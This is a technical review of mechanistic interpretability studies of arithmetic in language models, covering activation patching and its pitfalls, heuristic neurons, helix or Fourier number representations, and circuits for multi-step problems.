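The last row shows a weakness of the logit difference. The logit difference rises because the patch makes the target answer less likely, even though the source answer does not become more likely. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest also checking the two answers separately.

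Stolfo and colleagues repeated their map with log-probabilities. They added the rise in the source answer's log-probability to the fall in the target answer's. This sum equals the change in logit difference. They found the same important sites, so the peaks are not an artifact of the original measure, although it exaggerates their height.

### The first map of arithmetic

Stolfo and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to try to apply mechanistic interpretability to mathematical reasoning in transformers. They tested GPT-J, which has 28 layers, Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA with extra training on arithmetic. For each of the four basic operations, they wrote six templates, such as "How much is 25 plus 7?" and "25 + 7 =", and sampled 50 pairs of prompts per template, 1,200 in total. Each prompt began with two solved examples of the same operation. GPT-J got 68%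 of the problems right, with accuracy ranging from 41% on division to 83% on multiplication.

They patched the output of one attention or MLP block at a time. For GPT-J this took about 15 hours on a single processor for each type of block. Four sites stood out on the resulting map:

- the first-layer MLP at the first operand
- the first-layer MLP at the second operand
- the attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 at the last position
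- the MLPs around layer 20 at the last position.

The effects at the operands are unsurprising, since those tokens differ between the two prompts. When the researchers changed the operation instead, for example by asking for the product of 11 and 7 rather than their sum, the early effect moved to the word for the operation. The two sites at the last position stayed where they were.

This pattern suggests that attention carries the operands and the operation to the last position, where the MLPs compute the result. But the late MLPs could also have a large effect if they only passed on information about the operands. To distinguish these possibilities, Stolfo and colleagues chose pairs of problems with different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Copying a block's output from one problem into the other should disturb the answer if the output carries the operands, but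 make little difference if it carries only the result, which is 32 in both cases.

The researchers summarised each map by the share of the total MLP effect that came from the second half of the layers at the last position. They computed this share by summing $\log(\text{IE} + 1)$ over those MLPs and dividing by the same sum over all MLPs at all positions.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Share when results differ | Share when results are the same |
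|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 67.8% | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers as words | 81.3% | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 59.9% | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 97.2% | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat | 85.6% | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three operands | 0.9% | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| The same after fine-tuning | 39.7% | 24.7% | 13.6% |

In every two-operand test, the late MLPs lost most of their share when the result stayed the same. For LLaMA and Goat, the evidence covers only single-digit results, because their tokenizer splits longer numbers into digits.

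The shares are more informative here than the raw effects, which would probably have shrunk anyway. When the two prompts have the same answer, the formula depends only on how the patch changes that answer's probability. If the patch multiplies the probability by $k$, the effect is $(k-1)^2/2k$, which is 0.25 whether the probability doubles or halves. The starting probability is also seldom tiny, because the answer is correct for the target prompt too.

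The shift in the peaks also fits the explanation. The MLPs at layers 19 and 20 had the largest effect in pairs with different results, but those at layers 14 to 18 had the largest effect in pairs with the same result. The attention effects kept roughly the same shape and peaked at layer 13 in both conditions. In GPT-J, layer 14 is the first at which an MLP can use an operand fetched at layer 13. In the same-result pairs, patches at layers 19 and 20 were the most likely to correct a wrong answer, while patches at layers 14 to 17 were the most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

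The control is strong evidence that the late MLPs write something that depends on the result, but it doesn't show that they write the whole number. All problems with the answer 32 have the same last digit and approximate size, so an MLP that supplied only one of these would pass the same test. The control does rule out some partial quantities, such as the carry, because 25 + 7 and 20 + 12 have the same sum but only the first involves a carry.

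Stolfo and colleagues also mapped the effects on two tasks without arithmetic. In one, the model had to find a number in the prompt, as in "Paul has 5 apples and 8 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" The late MLPs had 8.7% of the effect on this task, so their large share in arithmetic isn't simply due to the model having to produce a number. On factual questions, such as which country Paris is the capital of, their share was 4.2%, and the main site of the effect was in the early layers at the subject's position.

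The factual result does not rule out that GPT-J recalls memorised sums. A fact about Paris depends on one name, so the model can retrieve it as soon as it has processed that name. A memorised sum depends on both operands and the operation, which are all available together at the last position, so recall could take place there too.

For problems with three operands, Stolfo and colleagues used one template for each of 29 combinations of two operations, such as a division followed by a subtraction. GPT-J got fewer than 10% right, so they switched to Pythia 2.8B, which took less compute to train. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of each combination, none of which appeared in the patching test. Fine-tuning raised Pythia's accuracy from 0.9% to 39.7%.

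Before fine-tuning, the only important MLPs were those in the early layers at the operands and the one in the last layer at the last position. After fine-tuning, a site in the middle-to-late layers became important at the last position, as in two-operand problems. This links the site to the ability to solve the problem, but the map from before fine-tuning is a weak baseline because the model got almost every answer wrong.

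The fixed-result control was also less decisive with three operands. The late MLPs kept more than half of their share after fine-tuning, compared with about a tenth in GPT-J on two operands. This may be because problems with the same final result can have different intermediate values, which some of the late MLPs may carry. A later section covers attempts to patch intermediate values directly.

### Computing a sum and checking one

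In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) compared where models compute a sum with where they check one. They studied Qwen2.5-1.5B, its mathematical version, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3-Mini. Each prompt contained a short word problem with a worked solution, and the model had to judge whether the solution was valid.

Instead of patching every part of the model in turn, they used a faster approximation called edge attribution patching. It estimates the effect of replacing a state as

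$$(z_{\text{source}} - z_{\text{target}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial z}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and the derivative comes from the target run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every connection between components at once. The estimate assumes that the output changes in proportion to the state, so it can be wrong for large changes.

The models were fairly good at spotting an error that appeared only once, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." Depending on the model, they correctly classified both the faulty solution and its error-free counterpart in about 60% to 99% of cases. When the solution repeated the wrong number, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples," accuracy fell to between 3% and 41%.

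The circuits for checking relied on attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits after the equals sign with the digits of the final answer. If both places contain the same wrong result, such as 16 for 5 + 8, those heads still find a match. But when Bertolazzi and colleagues cut off the prompt at "5 + 8 =", all four models gave the correct result every time. The circuits for computing it lay mainly in higher layers, and linear probes could read the correct result reliably only there.

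A check in the middle layers can't use a sum that the model computes in later layers. To test this explanation, Bertolazzi and colleagues moved information from a late layer to an early one in Qwen2.5-1.5B. This model has a separate token for each digit, and every result in these problems lies between 10 and 18, so the first digit is always 1 and the model has to work out the second digit at that position. The researchers took the layer 22 state at the 1 and added it to the layer 1 state at the next position, where the solution contained the wrong second digit. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on errors in one place did not fall much.

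The results for Phi-3-Mini provide a little more support. It was the only model in which a probe already reached substantial accuracy at the middle layers, and it was also the best at detecting repeated errors.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that checking happens too early than that the models calculate. Only 45 ordered pairs of single digits have a two-digit sum, and all of them probably appeared many times in the models' training data. The late layers might therefore produce 13 from memory rather than by calculation.

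### What can mislead a patching map

Patching can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the source is "17 + 26 =" and the target is "17 + 25 =", a head that passes on the 17 produces nearly the same output in both runs, so patching it changes little. The same applies to a component that recognises the prompt as an addition problem. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences for exploring a model, because such differences show more precisely what each component tracks. To confirm that a proposed circuit is complete, researchers need prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

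Zhang and Nanda show how much the choice of prompts can matter in a task outside arithmetic. GPT-2 small can complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, including three that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda created the contrasting prompt by replacing the second "John", patching found at most one of those three heads. It found all three when they instead replaced "Mary" and the first "John" with unrelated names and measured the effect by the logit difference.

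Patching one layer at a time can also underestimate a calculation that several layers share. If the MLPs at layers 17 to 21 each supply part of a sum, then after one is replaced, the other four still contribute to the target's answer. Some researchers therefore patch a window of neighbouring layers. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLPs gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the single-layer effects added together. A window can therefore make a weak peak look strong, and its effect can only be attributed to the whole group of layers. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the effects are small.

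Other components may also compensate for the one the researcher has disturbed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which other components made up for about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% is often still visible, but it makes the disturbed component look less important than it is.

The direction of the patch matters for the same reason. Suppose we want to explain how the model solves one problent, using another as a contrast. Copying a state from the problem of interest into the contrast run is called denoising, and it tests whether that state is enough to restore the answer. Copying in the other direction is called noising, and it tests whether the state is necessary for producing the answer.

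Suppose the logit difference in favour of the right answer is 6 in the ordinary run and 0 in the contrast run. If the right answer requires two components together, denoising one has no effect because the other is still wrong, while noising one lowers the logit difference by 6. If either component is sufficient, denoising one raises the difference by 6 and noising one has no effect. Patching in only one direction would therefore miss both components in one of these cases.

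When both prompts are ordinary sums, a single patched run is denoising with respect to the source answer and noising with respect to the target answer. Stolfo and colleagues' formula averages the two effects, but the fraction for the source answer usually dominates, so their map mostly shows which states are enough to produce that answer.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a general account of why the two directions disagree. Let $Y(a, b)$ be the output when the component's state comes from prompt $a$ and the rest of the model runs on prompt $b$. With $c$ for the problem of interest and $d$ for the contrast, the interaction is

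$$\text{INT} = \underbrace{[Y(c,c) - Y(d,c)]}_{\text{noising}} - \underbrace{[Y(c,d) - Y(d,d)]}_{\text{denoising}}$$

In the example above, the interaction is 6 when the model needs both components and −6 when either is enough. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that it is zero if the later layers respond linearly, and that otherwise its possible size grows with the distance between the states in the two runs.

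In their experiments, noising and denoising ranked attention heads more similarly when the prompts were similar. For one subject-verb agreement task, in which the prompts differed by a single word, the two rankings in GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.996. For the John and Mary task, the correlation was 0.919 when the researchers swapped the names and 0.509 when they replaced all the names with unrelated ones. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was only 0.15. In GPT-2 small, the name-copying head with the strongest denoising effect (2.6) had a noising effect of only 0.3.

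Vaidvanathan and colleagues didn't test arithmetic, but Stolfo and colleagues drew their operands at random, so many of their pairs were far apart, and interactions may well affect the relative importance of blocks on their map. The obvious remedies are to use close pairs such as 17 + 25 and 17 + 26, to patch in both directions, and to patch groups of components together. Close pairs can still miss components, though. In the John and Mary task, noising with swapped names would have left four known members of the circuit out of the top 26 heads, because those heads contribute almost entirely through interactions.

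A patch may also put the model into a state that no prompt would produce. Some researchers create the contrasting run by adding random noise to the token vectors. Zhang and Nanda found that this can disrupt the mechanism being studied as well as remove the information. In the John and Mary task, the name-copying heads normally gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. With noise, they gave the two names 26% and 21%. Restoring a group of earlier heads fully recovered the model's preference for the correct name when the researchers had swapped names, but only about half of it when they had added noise.

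Bertolazzi and colleagues also went outside the normal range in one test, where they copied the attention patterns of the digit-comparing heads from one prompt to another and multiplied them by more than three. Attention weights normally sum to one, so it isn't clear that the heads have such a strong influence in an ordinary run.

Using two real prompts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. After a patch at layer 20, the last position may contain the operands 14 and 9 along with the result 32, a combination that no ordinary sum would produce in the model.

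### Patching and the logit lens

Patching and the logit lens can give different onset layers. In an informal test on Qwen2.5-7B, described in a forum comment, an interpretability researcher collected states from many prompts of the form "For example, 7x24=168" and patched them into other multiplications, at the equals sign and the first digits of the answer. At layer 20 of 28, the model very rarely produced the patched-in answer. The probability of that answer rose between layers 22 and 24, depending on the digit and how the states were chosen, and had levelled off by layer 24, where the logit lens had barely begun to favour the answer.

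The original poster replied with results from a linear probe. At layer 20, the probe predicted the output digit correctly 50.8% of the time, but it was about as confident at layer 5, where the model had almost certainly not finished the multiplication. These findings come from a comment thread with few details about the method, so the exact layers may be wrong.

The order is plausible, however, because a probe needs only clues to the answer, patching needs a state that later layers can turn into the answer, and the lens needs the answer in its final form. Wen and colleagues found a similar delay between probes and the lens in Qwen3-4B.

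Even so, the patching onset may come before the model has finished the calculation. Suppose that by layer 18, attention has brought both 25 and 7 to the last position, but no MLP has added them. If we copy the whole residual stream from that layer into a run on "14 + 9 =", the later MLPs can add 25 and 7, and the model will answer 32. The forum test partly avoided this problem because one version chose states by the product alone, regardless of the factors. Patching single MLP outputs also helps, since these do not include the operands that attention has added to the stream.

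Answers that belong to neither prompt can also be useful. If attention has copied only the 25 by the patched layer, later layers may add the 9 from the target prompt and produce 34. That would show that the patched state held an operand but not yet the result. Measuring only the probabilities of 32 and 23 would miss this.

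## The neurons and number features that produce the answer

Patching maps suggest that MLPs at the last position turn the operands into an answer, but the maps don't show how. There are two main proposals. In one, many neurons each respond to a simple number pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180, and the model outputs the number that fits the patterns best. In the other, the model stores numbers as positions on circles and adds them by adding angles. Researchers have found evidence for both in some of the same models, although the two proposals sound incompatible.

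### A circuit for two-operand problems

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, and reported most of their results for Llama 3 8B. Their prompts had four tokens, as in "226 - 68 =", and included no solved examples. For each of the four basic operations, they took 100 problems that the model solved and patched each MLP and attention head with its state from another, randomly chosen problem. They measured the indirect effect with the same formula as Stolfo and colleagues.

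The map looked much like the earlier one, and very few attention heads were important. Six were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20. Three heads served all four operations, and each copied information from one token to the equals sign. When the researchers stopped earlier tokens from influencing the states these heads copy, the circuit worked as well as before. The head that reads the second operand therefore seems to pass on only that number, not a sum the model has already computed there.

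A circuit is a subset of the model's components that reproduces most of its behaviour on a task. To test theirs, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of every component outside it with that component's average over all arithmetic prompts. They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

Here $NL$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. The formula compares $NL$ for the circuit ($c$), for the whole model ($M$) and for a model in which averages replace every component ($\emptyset$). On problems the model solves, $NL(M)$ is 1. If $NL$ is 0.5 with everything replaced and 0.98 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.48/0.5 = 0.96.

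The average over the four operations was 0.96, which Nikankin and colleagues describe as 96% of the model's performance, but this is not the share of correct answers. $NL$ reaches 1 only if the correct answer is the top token, so an average of 0.96 could mean that the circuit fails badly on a few problems or narrowly on many. The circuit also contains all the MLPs, so at this stage the figure mainly shows that the model can do without most of its attention heads.

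To narrow down which layers hold the answer, Nikankin and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer and position, with one label for each of the 1,000 possible answers. The probes could read the answer with high accuracy only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onward. They could not read it at the second operand, even though the model already has both numbers and the operation by that point.

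Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, put the onset in the same model at layer 19, the first layer where their probe was right more than half the time. They trained one probe for all four operations on about 7,500 problems, fewer than eight per possible answer. Nikankin and colleagues used a much larger set, 80% of the problems the model solved, which may explain why their probes succeeded at earlier layers.

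### Neurons that respond to number patterns

Leaving out the constant term, we can write the output of an MLP as a sum over its neurons:

$$m = \sum_n a_n v_n$$

where $a_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$ and $v_n$ is a fixed vector. The activation determines how much of $v_n$ the neuron adds to the residual stream. Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons one at a time and found that few had a large effect. From layer 16 onwards, 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. The important neurons depended on the operation. For two different operations, the neurons important to both made up on average 54% of those important to either.

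To find out what these neurons do, the researchers plotted each one's activation against the two operands. They also applied the logit lens to $v_n$ to see which numbers the neuron promotes. Many neurons turned out to follow a simple rule, which the researchers call a heuristic. The rules concern:

- a range, such as a result between 150 and 180
- a remainder, such as an even first operand
- a digit pattern, such as a 5 in the tens place of the result
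- two equal operands
- a small set of possible quotients, in division only.

Some heuristic neurons directly promote numbers that fit the rule. One neuron in layer 30, for example, responds when the two numbers in a subtraction are equal, and promotes 0. Others respond to a single operand, and the numbers they promote are often unrelated to the answer. Nikankin and colleagues think these neurons prepare information for later layers. Neurons in the first MLP also respond to simple properties of a single number, such as being greater than 100 or ending in 8.

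The researchers' main example is 226 - 68 = 158. A neuron in layer 24 responds to it because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of the numbers in that range. This rule alone leaves 31 candidates. The table adds three more rules of the kinds they list, chosen for this report to show how the rules combine.

| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | Even | Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | Tens digit is 5 | Rules met |
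|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| 153 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| 156 | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| 258 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 157 | yes | no | no | yes | 2 |

At least 31 of the numbers from 0 to 999 meet each rule, but only the number 158 meets all four. If each rule adds 1 to the logits of the numbers that meet it, and the logits are otherwise equal, 158 ranks first but gets less than 2% of the probability, because 16 numbers meet three rules and hundreds meet one or two. If each rule adds 5 instead, 158 gets about 90%. The proposal therefore requires many neurons that all push in the same direction.

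### How strong the evidence for heuristics is

Nikankin and colleagues matched neurons to rules with an automatic test. If 1,000 problems satisfy a rule, for example, the test takes the 1,000 problems that activate the neuron most and counts a match if at least 600 of them satisfy the rule. For neurons that directly promote results, the test first multiplies the activation by how strongly the neuron promotes the correct answer. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation matched at least one rule.

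That percentage depends on a lenient test. A neuron can pass even if 40% of the problems that activate it most strongly break the rule, and there are many rules it could match. For remainders alone, the list has 83 rules about the result and similar ones about the operands. The researchers wrote the list after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that it reflects patterns people can recognise.

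They also tested whether the neurons affect the answers. For each heuristic, they set its neurons to zero and measured accuracy on 100 problems that satisfied the rule and 100 that did not, all of which the intact model solved. Accuracy on the first group fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and by less on the second. In another test, they took a single problem, worked out which rules it satisfied and switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules.

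These tests show that the neurons' effects are specific to certain problems. They are weaker evidence that the rules correctly describe the neurons, because the matching procedure already favours neurons that promote the correct answer on the problems in question. Removing such neurons should hurt performance on those problems most, even if the rules describe them wrongly.

The rules also leave part of the calculation unexplained. A neuron can respond to results between 150 and 180 only if its input already reflects the approximate difference between 226 and 68. Calling the neuron a range heuristic does not explain how the model combines the two operands, whether before or within that neuron.

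In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average. Nikankin and colleagues had expected the opposite, that the model might fail on problems with too few matching neurons. The neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer's logit on the problems it got wrong, so the researchers attribute the errors to weak promotion of the right answer.

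### Heuristics during training

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether Pythia 6.9B begins with one method for arithmetic and later replaces it with another. The model's developers had published copies from different points in training. The researchers examined copies at intervals of 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the first with good arithmetic performance, to the end of training at step 143,000.

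The final model's heuristics appeared gradually during training. At each earlier stage, the neurons that already followed their final rule accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage, so the researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

Even the final Pythia model solves just 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions with operands up to 300, and the researchers analysed only the problems it got right. The training study therefore shows how arithmetic develops in a model that does it poorly. It might have developed differently in Llama 3 8B, which solves 97% of these additions.

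Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use heuristics rather than a robust algorithm or memorised problems, though they describe the heuristics themselves as memorised rules.

### Adding by rotation

The other proposal is based on how models represent numbers. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that a fine-tuned version of GPT-2 relied on Fourier features, which are quantities that rise and fall at regular intervals as a number increases. A feature with a period of 10, for example, has the same value for 7, 17 and 27. Nikankin and colleagues accept this finding but consider Fourier features only part of the mechanism, and note that the model had extra training on arithmetic.

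Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the same features in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning them. When they analysed GPT-J's states for the numbers 0 to 360, they found strong components with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the states also varied roughly along a straight line. They therefore modelled the state for a number $a$ as a weighted combination of

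$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Each pair of cosine and sine places the number on a circle, and the first term moves it along a line. A circle stretched along a line is a helix, so the paper calls the whole shape a generalised helix. Levy and Geva's digit probes used the circle with period 10 for the last digit.

To add two numbers in this form, the model can add their angles. For 17 + 25, the angles are:

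| Period | Angle for 17 | Angle for 25 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 360°, or 0° | the sum is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | remainder 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 432°, or 72° | the last digit is 2 |
| 100 | 61.2° | 90° | 151.2° | the last two digits are 42 |

Neighbouring numbers on the circle with period 100 are only 3.6 degrees apart. If the correct sum is 42 and the angle is wrong by up to 10 degrees, this circle only narrows the answer to between 40 and 44. The model then needs the last digit, which the smaller circles supply, to pick out 42. It also needs some information about overall size, because 42 and 142 are at the same point on every circle.

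Kantamneni and Tegmark used patching to check that GPT-J uses this representation. They ran the model on one sum and replaced the state at the first operand with either the real state for another number or a reconstruction of that state from the helix. The real state raised the logit of the new sum's answer by 8.34, and the helix reconstruction raised it by 7.21. A reconstruction from the circles alone raised it by 6.83, so the line added little. A standard statistical summary of the states with the same number of dimensions as the helix raised it by only 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

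They then traced the addition through GPT-J. Attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 carry the operands to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into the output. These layer ranges agree well with where Stolfo and colleagues' patching effects peaked.

When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept only about 1% of GPT-J's neurons and replaced the rest with their averages, the model still solved 80% of the problems. The inputs to the neurons they kept rose and fell with the two operands and their sum, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. With fitted waves in place of these inputs, the model retained about 75% of the performance it had with the real ones.

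The part of the process they could not find is the rotation itself. To add two angles $x$ and $y$, the model would need something like

$$\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

which multiplies a quantity from one operand by a quantity from the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the MLPs take in the two operands' helices and put out the sum's helix, but they could not isolate this multiplication. Rotation is therefore a good description of the inputs and outputs, and a hypothesis about what happens between them.

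The helix was also less important in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. The researchers suggest this is because Llama's MLPs have a different design, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the state. They acknowledge that rotation may be only one of several methods a model uses. On some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the statistical summary, so it probably misses something about how the model represents numbers.

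### Two paths for 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a different division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's 2024 model. They studied it through a replacement model with 30 million units called features, which are easier to interpret than the MLP neurons they replace. For a given prompt, they graphed how the features influence each other and the output, then tested parts of the graph by suppressing features in the original model.

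*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes two parallel paths for 36 + 59, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. According to an online review of the paper, the second path contains a feature that works like an entry in a lookup table. It responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. If the first path narrows the sum to between 90 and 99, the only number that fits both is 95.

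This method does not need a separate carry, but it needs a fairly good estimate of the sum. If the first path used only the tens digits, it could only narrow the sum to between 30 + 50 = 80 and 39 + 59 = 98. That range contains both 85 and 95, so the path must also use some information about the units digits.

The replacement model only approximates Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples as successes that capture a small part of what the model does. The two paths are good evidence that a model can add this way, but not that Haiku adds every pair of numbers this way.

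### How far the accounts agree

Much of the disagreement between the heuristics and rotation explanations comes from describing the same neurons in different terms. Suppose a neuron's input is $\cos(2\pi(s-8)/10) - 0.5$, where $s$ is the sum. The input is 0.5 when the sum ends in 8, 0.31 when it ends in 7 or 9, and negative for every other last digit. If the neuron outputs zero for negative inputs, it responds most strongly to sums ending in 8. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe this neuron as a wave with period 10, and Nikankin and colleagues' test would match it to the rule that the result ends in 8.

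Some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues list fit this interpretation. One neuron in layer 31 most strongly promotes ten numbers that all end in 63 or 64, including 164, 464 and 963, a pattern with period 100. Another neuron in the same layer most strongly promotes the ten numbers from 250 to 259. Circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 can't distinguish these numbers from those in 50–59 or 350–359, so this neuron must use information about overall size. Haiku's two paths are split in a similar way, with one for the size of the sum and the other for its last digit, which repeats every ten numbers.

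The most direct link comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model appears to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle of twelve, where it could have rotated August by half a turn.

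Their evidence comes partly from patching a few directions of the residual stream instead of the whole state. For each task, they trained a procedure to find directions that carry the operands or the result. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change either operand with over 95% success. Just after the MLP, their success at changing the month operand fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could change the result instead.

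The procedure searches for directions where patching works, which partly guarantees this success. Patches between tasks are a harder test. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, and across months, weekdays and hours such patches worked at least 40% of the time. Copying from the August question into an ordinary addition made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114, as we would expect if the patched state contained the last two digits but no reliable information about the hundreds.

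Feucht and colleagues then found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer, that the model uses for all four tasks. The neurons form groups, each of which responds to the sum with a particular period and writes to the circle with the same period. A neuron in the period-2 group therefore separates even sums from odd ones, as a remainder heuristic does, and is also part of a periodic representation of the sum.

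The researchers also steered the model by moving its state to the position of a different sum on each circle. This shifted the answers towards the intended months, but only when they enlarged the circles to ten times their normal size. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account by Goodfire, the company behind much of the work, therefore calls the explanation compelling but incomplete.

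One of the two remaining disagreements is about which problems each account covers. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four operations and found rules based on ranges, equal operands and remainders for divisors such as 7, which circles based on 2, 5, 10 and 100 don't readily explain. Kantamneni and Tegmark concentrated on adding numbers below 100, and the angle addition they describe does not explain multiplication. Both groups studied GPT-J, but its accuracy differed between their tasks. It solved 80.5% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's problems but only 23% of Nikankin and colleagues' additions, which used numbers up to 300 and a barer prompt.

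The other disagreement is about whether to call the method an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues take the models' errors as a sign that the models lack one. But the errors alone aren't enough to show this, because a model that adds angles imprecisely would also make mistakes. Tracing how a neuron's input combines the two operands would give better evidence, but neither group has fully done this.

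### Symbols, words and code

Most of these findings come from bare expressions such as "226 - 68 =". Naganna and colleagues tested whether the same neurons are important when the problem appears as Python code or in a short story. They used Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models, ranked the neurons separately for each format, and looked for neurons important in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and smaller among lower-ranked neurons.

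Keeping around 100 to 500 shared neurons in each late layer and replacing the other neurons there with averages gave faithfulness close to the full model's for addition and subtraction. Removing the shared neurons quickly lowered faithfulness, while removing equally many random neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that the model solved as code or as a story but got wrong as a bare expression. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that failures in one format mostly come from different activations in the same circuit.

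The patch doesn't fully support that conclusion. In the successful run, the shared neurons already promote the right answer, so copying their activations supplies that answer regardless of what caused the failure. The test does show that the rest of the model responds to these neurons in much the same way, whichever format the activations come from.

The neurons' importance was more consistent across formats than their rules. Under Nikankin and colleagues' test, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B were assigned exactly the same types of rule in all three formats (53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication). Partial agreement was much higher. On average, about 75% of the types assigned in either of two formats were assigned in both.

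### Arithmetic and language circuits

The same neurons could serve all these formats because they are specialised for arithmetic, or because the model uses them for almost everything. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared circuits for arithmetic and language in three Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The arithmetic problems had three terms, as in "2 * 1 + 3". The language tasks included choosing between "is" and "are" to match a subject.

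For each task, they used a gradient-based approximation of patching to score every connection between components, and kept the top 2.5% as the circuit. They then compared circuits by the share of connections they had in common and by how well the circuit from one task could perform another.

Circuits for arithmetic in digits and in number words were relatively similar, in line with Naganna and colleagues' results. Arithmetic and language circuits shared few connections, and neither worked well on the other's tasks. The type of input didn't explain this difference, because the circuit for writing "2 * 1 + 3" out in words did not closely resemble the one for calculating the answer. In Qwen3 8B, arithmetic and language circuits remained generally separate when the researchers changed the size of the circuits.

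Kisako and colleagues caution that a small overlap doesn't prove independence, since a few shared connections may account for much of the model's performance on both tasks. They also used only one method to find circuits.

In one of their tasks, the model had to name the first term to calculate in "6 + 2 * 5", which is 2 * 5. Neither the circuit for this task nor the arithmetic circuit could fully perform the other's task. The researchers suggest that models may compute several terms at once instead of working through an expression in steps. This evidence is indirect, because a model could calculate 2 * 5 first without using the components that let it name that term.

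## Intermediate values in multi-step problems

In a two-step problem such as "(17 + 25) - 9 =", patching can test whether the model uses the intermediate value, here 42. A patch can copy the intermediate value from a source prompt into a run on the target prompt before the model carries out the last step. If the model uses the copied value in that step, it gives an answer that is correct for neither prompt.

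Suppose the source prompt is "(31 + 25) - 9 =", with the intermediate value 56 and the answer 47. The target prompt is "(17 + 25) - 4 =", with the intermediate value 42 and the answer 38. We copy a state from the source run into the target run and look at the number the model writes.

| What the copied state supplies | What the target run then calculates | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | (17 + 25) - 4 | 38 |
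| Only the intermediate value 56 | 56 - 4 | 52 |
| The finished answer | nothing | 47 |
| Only the 9 | (17 + 25) - 9 | 33 |
| Only the 31 | (31 + 25) - 4 | 52 |

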